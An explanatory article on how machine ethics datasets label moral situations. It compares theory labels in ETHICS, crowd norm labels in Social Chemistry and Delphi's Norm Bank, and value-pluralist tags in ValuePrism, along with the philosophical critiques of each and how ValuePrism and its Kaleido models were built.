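# Plural-value and moral-foundations labels in machine ethics datasets

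## Three ways to label moral situations for a machine

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies whether computers can predict, explain or act on moral judgments. Much of its recent work depends on large datasets of short texts about human conduct, each paired with a label for some aspect of its moral character. Researchers train a model by showing it the texts and labels and adjusting it until its outputs come close to the labels, and they test a model by withholding the labels and counting how often its answers match them.

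Whether a dataset is used for training or testing, its labels determine what counts as a right answer. Suppose someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, and six of ten people judge the lie acceptable while four judge it wrong. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, a model trained on it gets no sign that anyone objected. Keeping all ten answers records the disagreement, but not that the four were thinking of honesty and the six of kindness. A language model may well have learned about these considerations from the ordinary text it was first trained on, but training on the majority labels would do little to bring that knowledge out, and testing against them would not reveal its absence.

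In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that statistical learning systems fit to averages by default, which obscures conflicts between values. This matters for testing too, because the value of matching human judgments depends on what those judgments recorded. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations mostly checked whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

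Machine ethics datasets use three kinds of label. A theory label records what researchers think an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, implies about a case. The standard example is the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced as a benchmark in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. A norm label is a rule of thumb, or a judgment of acceptability, that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote or chose for a situation. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected such rules, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) combined them with other material into the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training set for a system called Delphi. A plural tag names one of several considerations attached to the same situation or text, with no overall verdict. The ValuePrism dataset, by Sorensen and colleagues,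 consists of such tags.

| Dataset | Unit | Label | Source of the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | A scenario, or a small set of related ones | Reasonable or not; trait fits or not; more or less pleasant; clearly wrong or not | Crowdworkers; Reddit votes for the longer items | Over 130,000 scenarios |
| Social Chemistry 101 | A one-sentence situation | Free-text rules of thumb, each with 12 attributes | Crowdworkers | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations |
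| Commonsense Norm Bank | An action or a moral statement, often with context | Positive, discretionary or negative; agree or disagree | Earlier crowdsourced datasets | 1.7 million judgments |
| ValuePrism | A short situation | Values, rights and duties that support the act, oppose it, or could do either | The language model GPT-4, with checks by crowdworkers | 218,000 tags for 31,000 situations |

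### Theory labels

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS to measure what language models know about morality. They thought it was large enough for that but too small to teach models this knowledge reliably. It has five parts, each with a different task.

For justice, workers described how a character usually treats somebody, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. They also wrote claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". The model decides which explanations and claims are reasonable. Deontology is the family of theories that ground right and wrong in rules and duties. In some deontology scenarios, someone makes a request and someone else offers an excuse. In others, someone has a role and names a supposed duty that comes with it. The model decides whether the excuse or duty is reasonable. In the virtue part, each scenario comes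 with five character traits, and the model decides whether the character shows each one.

For the utilitarian part, workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. The model gives every scenario *s* a number *U(s)*, and training minimises −log σ(*U(s₁)* − *U(s₂)*), where *s₁* is the pleasanter scenario and σ is the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). This loss shrinks as *U(s₁)* rises above *U(s₂)*. The last part, commonsense morality, contains first-person accounts, and the model predicts whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. This part isn't based on an ethical theory, so its labels are closer to norm labels.

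The lie to the friend could be written in the deontology, virtue and utilitarian formats of ETHICS, as these invented examples show. In the deontology format, a friend asks for an honest opinion of his speech, and a worker marks the reply "But the truth would upset you" as a reasonable or unreasonable excuse. In the virtue format, Ana tells Ben that his dull speech was wonderful, and the trait "dishonest" fits. "Kind" might fit as well, but the collection method made it unlikely that both would be marked as fitting, because one worker wrote each scenario to show a single trait and other workers then added traits that it did not show. In the utilitarian format, hearing that one's speech was wonderful ranks above hearing that it was dull. This ranking compares the listener's experiences and does not assess the lie.

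Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach pluralistic, which is fair for the dataset as a whole, since it covers several theories. But each scenario belongs to one part of the dataset and carries only that part's label, so no record has labels for both honesty and kindness.

They also deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas. Several workers relabelled each crowdsourced scenario, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense items came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. A scenario about a white lie would probably pass this filter only if nearly everyone judged it the same way. A separate set of about 1,000 contentious scenarios was made from posts on which the voters split. The models of 2020 could barely tell these from the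 clear cases, scoring 56% to 69% on a measure where chance is 50%. This set records that people disagreed but has no field for what they disagreed about.

### Norm labels

Forbes and colleagues gathered one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of simple stories, and asked crowdworkers to write one to five rules of thumb for each. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." They told workers to write as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule also had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it, and rules for the same situation had to express distinct ideas.

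The rules for a situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the published example has four rules: injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. For the lie to the friend, workers might write "It's wrong to lie to your friends" and "It's kind to spare someone's feelings" (again an illustration), and the dataset could include both. The collection's Reddit confessions include a similar kind deception, in which the writer pretends to hate pickles so that a partner who loves them can have them all.

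Workers then isolated the action in each rule and filled in attributes such as how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, whether it is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel about it. The scope was deliberately limited to English-speaking cultures in North America.

The Norm Bank turns these records into questions with single answers. Jiang and colleagues took the action to be judged from each rule, used the original situation as context, and converted the good-or-bad attribute to a label of positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative. They also used whole rules as statements that a model should agree or disagree with. For example, it should agree that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and disagree with a reversed version that calls doing so rude. Social Chemistry supplies about 1.45 million of the bank's 1.67 million items,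 roughly five for each original rule, so the increase in size comes more from rephrasing than from new moral material. Most of the other items come from a corpus of short moral stories, a corpus of biased or offensive posts, and the short commonsense items of ETHICS.

Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on this bank to return a brief verdict on any act a user describes. It rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. To explain why moral judgment is hard for machines, Jiang and colleagues use a case much like the running example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where one norm forbids lying and another forbids hurting those you love. Yet the bank's main format gives each act only one class. An entry for the lie might be classed as "discretionary", with the phrase "it's okay" attached, which would record the result of weighing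 the two norms but not the norms themselves.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the project, reports that Delphi's answers match the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen items. It describes those workers as primarily educated, white and living in the United States. It also defends pooling moral rules with conventions, arguing that recent moral psychology finds no coherent line between them. A label from the bank therefore separates bad manners from cruelty only by degree or wording.

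Both kinds of label are still in use. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, drew samples from the Norm Bank and ETHICS and turned every item into a true-or-false claim. They had four open-weight language models label the items without seeing any human labels, by searching for the most coherent set of answers. All four reached at least 81% accuracy on the Norm Bank sample, and one reached 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS. If models can reproduce the labels this well without being taught them, learning the labels is no longer the hard part, and it matters more whether the labels record what people think about when they judge.

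### Plural tags

Value pluralism, the view in moral philosophy that there are several values which cannot be reduced to one, motivates the third kind of label. The opposite view, monism, holds that a single value, such as happiness, underlies all the rest. Pluralism also differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can think that honesty and friendship both really matter for everybody, and that they sometimes conflict. Sorensen and colleagues draw on pluralism without firmly committing to it.

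ValuePrism sorts moral considerations into values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights (claims that people have against others or society) and duties (obligations that people owe). GPT-4 generated the considerations, about seven per situation on average. Each is labeled for relevance, which is whether it bears on the situation, and valence, which is whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. The running case, "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings," is the ValuePrism paper's own example of the format. Honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant. Each tag can come with a sentence of explanation, but the record doesn't include a verdict on whether to tell the lie, or how heavily honesty should count against the friend's well-being.

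Another set of plural tags comes from moral foundations theory in psychology, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. The theory holds that people's moral concerns fall into a few families with an innate basis. The original version has five. Care is concern about suffering and harm. Fairness covers cheating, reciprocity and giving people their due. Loyalty is about standing by one's group and not betraying it. Authority is about respect for legitimate rank, tradition and order. Purity, also called sanctity, is about keeping body and spirit from what seems degrading or disgusting. Annotators have marked these foundations in posts from Twitter and Reddit.

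The foundation tags on these posts look like ValuePrism tags, but they record the moral concerns that a writer expresses. A ValuePrism tag lists a consideration that bears on an act, whether or not anybody has mentioned it. Two people might post about the same white lie. If one writes "She would have been crushed", an annotator might tag care, and if the other writes "Friends don't do that to each other", the tag might be loyalty. Both tags can be correct, though each leaves out a consideration that bears on the lie. A purity tag is also accurate when a writer invokes purity, even if most readers think it has no bearing on the act. There is no honesty foundation, so an annotator has to place a complaint about lying under another foundation, such as fairness or loyalty, or leave it without one.

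The kinds overlap in Social Chemistry, where a single rule can carry a norm label and several plural tags at once. Workers could assign each rule any number of five moral foundations, from none to all. Forbes and colleagues left out liberty, which the theory later added as a sixth foundation, and merged each foundation with its violation, so that care and harm form one tag. The tag doesn't indicate whether the behavior is good or bad, which a separate attribute records. "It's kind to spare someone's feelings" and "It's cruel to mock a friend" would presumably both get the care/harm tag.

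### What it would mean to capture moral thinking

The claim that plural tags capture human moral thinking better than the other labels can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

It can mean that the tags match the considerations people use. The natural check is to compare the tags with the reasons people give unprompted. Asking people whether a tag looks sensible is a weaker check, because someone may accept "right to know the truth" as relevant to the lie without having thought of it themselves.

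It can mean that people apply the tags consistently, so that two annotators who read the same text agree more often than they would by chance. Low agreement is a bad sign but an ambiguous one, because the categories may be vague, or the annotators may understand them perfectly well and see different things at stake.

A third meaning is that the tags predict people's judgments. If they record the considerations behind a judgment, then adding them to the text should make it easier to predict both the verdict and how much people will disagree about it. The lie has one tag against it and one in favour, so opinions about it should be more divided than opinions about an act whose tags are all against it or all in favour.

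Finally, the tags should be valid across groups. It would be a problem if a category that is coherent for educated Americans were not coherent elsewhere, or if a concern common in another society had no tag. People of different countries, religions or politics may still give loyalty or honesty very different weight without undermining the categories.

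## What each kind of label assumes about moral thinking

Theory labels assume that ethical theories identify what matters in a case. Norm labels assume that ordinary people's judgments, collected in large numbers, contain a pattern worth learning. Plural tags assume that several considerations bear on one act and that it helps to list them before weighing them. Philosophers have argued about this last idea since 1930.

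### Theories and the factors they share

Hendrycks and colleagues give four reasons for building ETHICS around established theories. The theories contain centuries of thought from several cultures, which computer scientists should not try to reinvent. People support different theories, so relying on one alone would be arbitrary. The theories also make up for each other's practical weaknesses. For example, finding the act that maximises everyone's well-being is a hard optimisation problem, and other theories offer shortcuts. Finally, everyday moral intuitions are sometimes inconsistent, and a theory can help settle disagreements between them.

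This last reason is hard to reconcile with leaving out ambiguous dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every item to have a clear answer. They treat "I broke into a building" as wrong, for example, on the assumption that the text contains everything relevant (so the narrator isn't a firefighter on a rescue). This rule is sensible for a benchmark, because nobody can fairly mark a model wrong on a question with no agreed answer. But a theory has most to add where intuitions compete, which is also where theories tend to disagree, so a dataset of near-unanimous cases contains little that could distinguish one theory from another. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both condemn an ordinary burglary, but they might well disagree about the lie to the friend.

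The philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the dataset misrepresents how moral theories differ. ETHICS assigns rules to deontology, pleasantness to utilitarianism and character traits to virtue ethics. But a theory from any of these families can include rules, consequences and traits. The theories differ in which of these are basic and which are derived from the others.

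A rule utilitarian accepts the rule "Don't lie to your friends" if following it has the best consequences overall. A deontologist may hold it as a duty whatever the consequences, and a virtue ethicist may see it as a rough summary of what an honest person does. All three could mark the same excuse for lying as unreasonable, so the label would not show which theory it came from.

The utilitarian part uses rankings of pleasantness, but Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin point out that only one version of utilitarianism, hedonism, counts only pleasure and pain. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call pleasantness a stand-in for well-being, since they chose it because pleasure and pain influence well-being especially strongly. A more serious departure seems to be that the workers ranked each scenario only for the person in it, whereas utilitarianism adds up the well-being of everyone affected.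 One model trained on these rankings gave a higher score to "Everyone on Earth died" than to "I got into a severe car accident". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to insensitivity to scale, but the task never required the model to add up well-being across people.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also audited the data by relabelling 100 random prompts from each of the three parts named after an ethical theory. In the utilitarian part, they disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs and thought that 17% could not be answered correctly without more context. In the deontology part, 8% needed more context, and 18% could be answered without thinking about ethics by anyone who knew what is physically impossible. An invented example is a request to fetch the post, met with the excuse "But the letterbox is on the moon".

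The 19% figure needs some caution because it comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 12% and 28%. The workers had also ranked the scenarios from the point of view of a typical American. That is a question about what people enjoy, and training in moral philosophy doesn't make anybody an expert on it. The 18% figure is harder to dismiss, because a question that can be answered without ethics is a poor test of ethics, whoever labels it.

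Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's last objection is to starting from theories at all. They doubt that people who act morally do so by applying general theories, and they note that philosophers dispute whether people should. For example, someone who visits a sick friend purely out of duty may be missing something about friendship. They also cite Ellemers and colleagues' (2019) review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, which concluded that research on abstract moral principles had not established what those principles imply in specific situations.

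They suggest the MFQ-2, a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, as a more promising starting point because its developers paid attention to whether it measures what it claims to, including outside Western countries. Using it would change the goal as well as the instrument, since it measures what people care about and wasn't designed to determine whether a given lie is wrong.

If the objection about structure is right, ETHICS labelled cases by kind of consideration (a duty, a trait, an experience) rather than by theory. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that models must know the "morally relevant factors" that each system emphasises. On this reading, the dataset already assumes that there are several factors, and its weakness is that it never records more than one for the same case.

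### When a crowd's average becomes a prescription

The case for norm labels starts from the difficulty of applying principles. In their journal article on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues argue that abstract rules conflict in real situations, often with no conclusive way to resolve them, and that a model can get around this by learning from examples. They add that researchers who write down principles have to rely heavily on their own moral views, and that collecting other people's judgments reduces this reliance. Their approach follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to put many cases to many people and look for the principles behind their answers. His proposal was more selective than crowdsourcing, however, because he wanted only the considered judgments of people who met his standards for a competent judge.

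Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to the first version of Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and extended their argument to similar systems in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They begin by supposing that the training works perfectly. The model then learns a probability *p*(*j* | *s*) that matches how often the workers gave judgment *j* in response to *s*, a description of a situation. At best, it predicts how that population would have answered at that time. This prediction is descriptive, and researchers could check it as they would check a survey.

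But Delphi's users see the answer "It's wrong", which is a claim about how people ought to act rather than a forecast. The average view is thus presented as the correct one. Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. An ox has a true weight that anyone can check on a scale, but nothing similar exists for the morality of a lie. They also point out that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and that a model trained on that majority's judgments could inherit those views. Societies have often corrected their moral mistakes, including the defence of slavery, because somebody dissented and argued. A model that returns a verdict leaves no room for that argument, and it is unclear who would be accountable for the verdict.

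They also criticize the content. Delphi answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It answers "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, conflating a health question with a religious rule. Short texts also leave out context that can change people's judgments. In a study they cite, participants resolved the same dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

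The main argument is strong against a machine that gives verdicts but weaker against the dataset. A system could use the same labels to produce a purely descriptive sentence, such as "Most of these American crowdworkers would call this wrong." Much therefore depends on how the builders describe the labels, and their wording has changed. In a revised version of the Delphi preprint, Jiang and colleagues still described a match with the crowdworkers' labels as the "correct judgment". In their 2025 journal article, they call it only a match and add that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments.

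In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues concede that a model built only from crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's prejudices. Rawls faced the same difficulty and later argued that ethics has to use principles and judgments to correct each other. Jiang and colleagues tried two systems inspired by this idea. For one, they first tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". It failed in 1.3% of cases. They then gathered new crowd judgments on questions Delphi had got wrong, many of them about social justice, and retrained it, which reduced the failures to 0.7%. The other system combines Delphi's judgments with ten written moral principles and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions.

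The original Delphi's failures fell from 1.3% to 0.2% when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right". Perhaps the model had partly been responding to the first wording as a claim about how poor people are in fact treated. If so, description and prescription were mixed up in the model as well as in the debate about it.

In their reply, the researchers concede much of what Talat and colleagues said. To count 1.3% of the answers as failures, they needed a standard that didn't come from the crowd, and they took one from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also haven't given up prescriptive uses. In the journal article, they call for teaching AI systems with "moral textbooks", and in one experiment they use Delphi to select the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories.

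Talat and colleagues argue that diverse judgments are fine in a description, but that a moral system built from conflicting judgments would contradict itself. This is true of verdicts, since a lie can't be both wrong and acceptable overall, but not of the considerations that plural tags record. "Honesty counts against the lie" and "kindness counts in favour of it" can both be correct, so a dataset can keep both without contradiction. Someone still has to decide which considerations are relevant, and if a crowd decides by majority, some of the averaging problem comes back.

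### Ross's duties and the missing act of weighing

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of moral thinking as involving several considerations. He thought people have a number of basic duties and that no single principle underlies them all. He listed seven: keeping faith with others (including keeping promises and not lying), making up for one's wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself, and not harming anyone. He did not claim the list was complete.

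Ross called these prima facie duties, a phrase he apologised for because it suggests a duty that only appears to exist. He meant a consideration that really counts, and that would settle what to do if nothing else were relevant. When such duties conflict, the right act depends on which is more pressing in the circumstances. Ross thought that some are usually more pressing than others, and that not harming people normally comes before helping them. But he gave no fixed ranking, and he left each case to a judgment that could never be certain.

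Ross would analyse the lie to the friend much as ValuePrism records it. Keeping faith counts against the lie, because Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. Sparing the friend pain counts in favour of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Ross, and they designed some of their deontology items so that a request conflicts with an excuse. But the ETHICS label records only the outcome of that conflict, whereas ValuePrism records both sides.

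A tag list identifies the relevant considerations, as the first half of Ross's account does, but it doesn't weigh them. Suppose the friend has asked three times for the plain truth. Honesty still opposes the lie and kindness still supports it, so the tags could stay the same even though honesty now seems to matter more. Counting tags can't replace weighing either, because "honesty" as a value, "telling the truth" as a duty and "knowing the truth" as a right may be one consideration under three names, which a simple count would treat as three.

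A utilitarian could accept every tag on the list and explain that honesty matters because trust makes people's lives go better, so the resemblance to Ross doesn't show that Ross was right. The tags don't record whether a consideration is basic or derived, a gap that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also found in ETHICS. The gap matters less in ValuePrism because its tags aren't named after theories. They assume only that people consider more than one thing when they judge, which monists can accept.

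### Considerations that change direction

Ross assumed that each of his duties always counts the same way. A promise, for example, is always a reason to do what was promised, even when other duties outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who defends moral particularism, denies this in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that a feature that supports an act in one case may be neutral in another or even count against the act. In his best-known example, you borrow a book from someone and then discover that he stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. Dancy says that in this case it is no reason at all, rather than a weak reason outweighed by the library's claim.

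A defender of Ross can answer that the original reason was badly described. On this view, having borrowed the book from someone entitled to lend it always counts as a reason to return it, so the exception disappears. Dancy would expect the new description to have exceptions too. The dispute is still open, but both sides agree that a short name like "honesty" or "pleasure" may not settle whether a consideration counts for or against an act.

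In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. Ross would presumably say that the child's pleasure in the last case counts slightly in favour of the killing but is heavily outweighed. Dancy could say that pleasure in a pointless killing counts for nothing, or makes it worse. Both accounts give the same verdict, so a verdict label could not distinguish them, but a tag recording whether the pleasure counts for or against the killing could.

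ValuePrism can accommodate much of Dancy's point because its tags belong to situations, so pleasure doesn't have to support every act that produces it. The "either" valence also leaves the direction open when the short description omits details that would settle it. But "either" doesn't record which details would settle the direction, and Dancy would say that knowing this is a large part of moral understanding. It also doesn't fit his book example well, where learning of a theft makes a consideration irrelevant. To capture that change, someone would have to add the theft to the description and tag the situation again.

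### Whether moral judgments have anything in common

Another argument for recording several considerations is that moral verdicts may not all be of one kind. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Thalia Wheatley asked in *The Disunity of Morality and Why It Matters to Philosophy* (2012) and *Are Moral Judgments Unified?* (2014) whether all moral judgments share a feature that distinguishes them from other judgments. In the later paper they consider six candidates: what the judgments are about, how making them feels, their force, their form, their function, and the brain mechanisms behind them. They conclude that none of these unifies moral judgments. Judgments about harm, dishonesty and sexual taboos may have little more in common than the word "wrong". The two recommend that researchers study smaller, carefully defined groups of judgments instead of generalising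 about moral judgment as a whole.

In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Stich reviews decades of attempts to say what separates moral judgments from other judgments about how to behave, and argues that they have not succeeded. His conclusion is related to Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's but separate from it, because even if morality had a clear boundary, the judgments inside it might still be a mixture.

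If either is right, a single verdict label may mix different things. Delphi's published answers include "It's dangerous" for throwing a metal ball, "It's rude" for throwing a meatball and "It's wrong" for killing a bear, and the Norm Bank's three-way format would presumably class all of them as negative. A model that predicts "negative" well could be predicting danger in some cases and rudeness in others, and its overall accuracy would not reveal which. Jiang and colleagues take the opposite approach and pool moral rules with conventions. But the lack of a clear line between the two groups doesn't make their members alike, and finer labels would let researchers check whether they are.

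The argument that moral judgments come in several kinds supports using more than one label, but it does not support any particular list of labels, because it does not show how many kinds there are or where the divisions fall. The judgments might even shade into each other with no natural divisions. The same argument applies within each category. "Fairness", for example, covers equal shares, shares in proportion to work, and impartial procedures, which may have no more in common with each other than moral judgments in general do.

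The existing lists of moral considerations differ. Ross counts lying as a breach of faith, but the original five moral foundations have no category for honesty. They do include purity, which is not among Ross's duties. ValuePrism has no closed list of considerations, but it still sorts them into values, rights and duties. Only evidence about how people make moral judgements could favour one of these schemes over another.

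### Describing what people value and evaluating what is right

Even a list that matched people's moral thinking exactly would only describe how they think, not establish what is right. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of 92 papers on morality in language technology, Vida, Simon and Lauscher found that researchers often blur this distinction. Of those papers, 59 mention a framework from moral psychology, and 49 of those build on moral foundations theory. Only 26 mention an ethical theory, and 16 discuss one in any detail. About two thirds of the papers never define their moral terms. One calls moral foundations theory an ethical framework, but Vida and colleagues point out that the theory belongs to psychology and contains no principles about what is right.

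*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate the moral reasoning of language models, turns the distinction into two tasks. The moral value problem is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments *j* that a population *π* would give to a moral question *q*. The moral norm problem is to produce a judgment, given a question and an ethical theory, and a justification that validly derives the judgment from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model might correctly predict that 60% of people accept the lie to the friend but be unable to justify either answer, or it might give a flawless Kantian argument against the lie and find that most people reject the argument.

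Kierans and colleagues argue that moral foundations don't specify how to get from a moral concern to a verdict. A model that reliably treats harm as important, in line with the care foundation, could still reason in different ways. It could add up the harm to everyone affected, as a utilitarian would, refuse to use a person merely as a means however much harm that would prevent, as a Kantian would, or ask what a compassionate person would do, as a virtue ethicist would. These approaches can lead to different verdicts. Kierans and colleagues therefore object to benchmarks that score a model on moral foundations and present the result as a measure of moral reasoning. They also warn that a model can list relevant considerations without using them in its argument, and that some scoring schemes reward it for the list.

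They group ETHICS with the benchmarks that score agreement with human judgments rather than those that score theory-based reasoning. This fits the audit's finding that the theories gave the dataset its format while crowdworkers supplied most of the answers. By the same test, the Norm Bank is clearly descriptive, and so are plural tags, as long as a tag is correct because people agree on it.

Plural tags are somewhat relevant to the norm problem, because applying a principle to a case requires first noticing which features of the case matter. Kierans and colleagues say that no general method exists for identifying these features and that current tests cover only the ones their designers anticipated. A large set of tagged situations could partly fill this gap if the tags are accurate and leave out nothing important.

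Their definition of the norm problem is less suited to pluralist theories, however. It requires a valid derivation of the verdict from principles, and on Ross's view there often isn't one, since getting from conflicting duties to a decision takes judgment rather than deduction. An evaluator who accepted Ross's theory could check whether a model had noticed the duties involved in the lie and given each some weight, but would have no principle in the theory for checking whether the model had weighed them correctly.

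## How ValuePrism was built and what human raters found

A language model wrote the tags in ValuePrism, and people then rated them. How closely the dataset reflects human moral thinking therefore depends on what the model was asked to write and what the raters were asked to judge.

### From Delphi queries to tagged situations

ValuePrism's situations came from queries that the public submitted to Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues had put online as a demo. Between 2021 and 2023, users who had agreed to have their queries recorded submitted 1.3 million. Sorensen and colleagues kept about 31,000 of these. They used a smaller language model, Flan-T5, to discard entries that weren't actions or had nothing to do with morality, and they removed questions by keyword. Much of the material was toxic or sexually explicit, so they drew 95% of the final set from the milder entries and 5% from the rest.

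People who try out a moral machine tend to give it odd cases, and the dataset reflects this. When the researchers grouped similar situations, the largest group, with 732 entries, was about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest, on giving to charity, had 81. Other groups were about killing bears, sparing mosquitoes and the trolley problem, and 62 entries were versions of the lie to the friend. Single entries include "Killing a potato to save a frog" and "Tipping to your landlord". The dataset also has many ordinary acts, such as calling your dad on his birthday, but it is not a representative sample of the moral situations people meet.

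The researchers then had GPT-4 write the considerations. They say that listing everything that bears on an act is hard work, so paying crowdworkers to do it for 31,000 situations would have cost too much, whereas GPT-4 did it for $1,043.80. Their other reason was that, in informal comparisons, GPT-4's lists were often broader than their own, though less precise.

The prompt defined values, rights and duties for GPT-4. Its examples of values included happiness, justice and freedom. According to the prompt, rights usually have moral or legal grounds and can be positive, like a right to education, or negative, like a right not to be enslaved. Duties give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, and breaking one may justify blame and guilt.

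The researchers asked GPT-4 to list any considerations people might consider relevant, even if they opposed each other. For each one, it gave a valence and an explanation of one to three sentences. It could also answer that no value, right or duty applied. The researchers also asked whether each duty was owed to a particular person, but left this out of the final dataset.

| Type | Total | Distinct wordings | Average per situation |
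|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

The middle column counts different phrasings of the same idea separately. "Duty of honesty", "Duty to be honest", "Duty to be truthful" and "Duty to tell the truth" all appear in the researchers' summary of frequent duties. GPT-4 used each value about 23 times on average but each duty fewer than six times, probably because it often worded duties to fit the situation.

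Here is one complete entry, for "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital", with the explanations shortened.

| Type | Consideration | Valence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Opposes | High speed raises the risk of accidents |
| Value | Well-being | Supports | The wife may need urgent care |
| Value | Respect for the law | Opposes | Society depends on people obeying rules |
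| Right | Right to access healthcare | Supports | She has a right to timely treatment |
| Right | Right to safety | Opposes | Other road users have a right not to be endangered |
| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | Supports | A husband or wife should seek care for the other |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Opposes | Citizens should keep to the speed limit |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Opposes | Drivers should respect the safety of others |

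This list is sensible, and most people would probably recognise the conflict in it. Five tags are against the drive and three are for it, but safety and the law each appear twice. The situation doesn't include how ill the wife is, and many people would decide based on that.

Many of the values in the dataset aren't moral ones. GPT-4 listed "economic pragmatism" in favour of using a friend's coupon and "compatibility" in favour of marrying a woman with a nice personality. The model the researchers trained on ValuePrism lists efficiency as a reason for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road". These all fit the definition of a value as something people pursue. The breadth is apparently deliberate, since the paper's opening examples of decisions that reflect values include how to spend a Sunday afternoon.

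There is a good case for this breadth. People deciding how fast to drive weigh saving time against safety, and a list without efficiency would make speeding look as if it had no benefits. But the dataset has no field that separates moral considerations from practical or self-interested ones, so anyone studying moral thinking in particular has to sort the tags first. Two people would probably sort them differently, because there is little agreement on which considerations count as moral.

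### How Kaleido learns from the lists

Sorensen and colleagues used the dataset to train Kaleido, short for Value Kaleidoscope, in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with 3 billion as the standard. They trained the model on four tasks at once: generating considerations for a situation, judging whether a given consideration is relevant, giving its valence, and explaining how it connects to the situation.

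The training examples for three of these came directly from GPT-4's output. Relevance was harder, because a model can't learn to answer "No" from relevant examples alone. The researchers therefore made negative examples by pairing each situation with considerations that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. One example pairs "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does" with punctuality, and the correct answer is "No".

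Most such pairs really are irrelevant, but the method doesn't distinguish irrelevant considerations from relevant ones that GPT-4 left out. For example, GPT-4 didn't list compassion for the drive to the hospital. If the sampling had paired the two, Kaleido would have been trained to treat compassion as irrelevant to rushing a sick wife to a doctor. The researchers acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the task is to predict whether GPT-4 would list the consideration.

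To produce a full list for a new situation, the system generates 100 candidates and scores each for relevance. It drops those below a threshold, then removes any that are too similar in wording or meaning to a higher-scoring one. For "Biking to work instead of driving", it drops "non-discrimination" as irrelevant and "contribute to a cleaner environment" as a near-copy of "be environmentally responsible". The researchers set the thresholds to match GPT-4's lists as closely as possible on situations held back from training. Changing them can make the lists shorter or longer.

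Kaleido's tags change with context. For "Leticia kisses Marco", it tags consent as relevant and able to count either way. If the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes the kiss. Health normally hardly matters to a kiss, but it becomes relevant and opposes this one if the description adds that Marco is sick. Particularists like Dancy emphasise this kind of shift. This is only one example, although the researchers say that other variations they tried behaved the same way.

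The system also makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, it lists rule-following, law-abiding behaviour, and the duty to follow traffic laws, and labels all three as opposing the act. On the most natural reading, the person is driving at the speed limit, which is legal. The considerations are relevant but their valences are wrong, perhaps because most of the fast driving in the training data was illegal.

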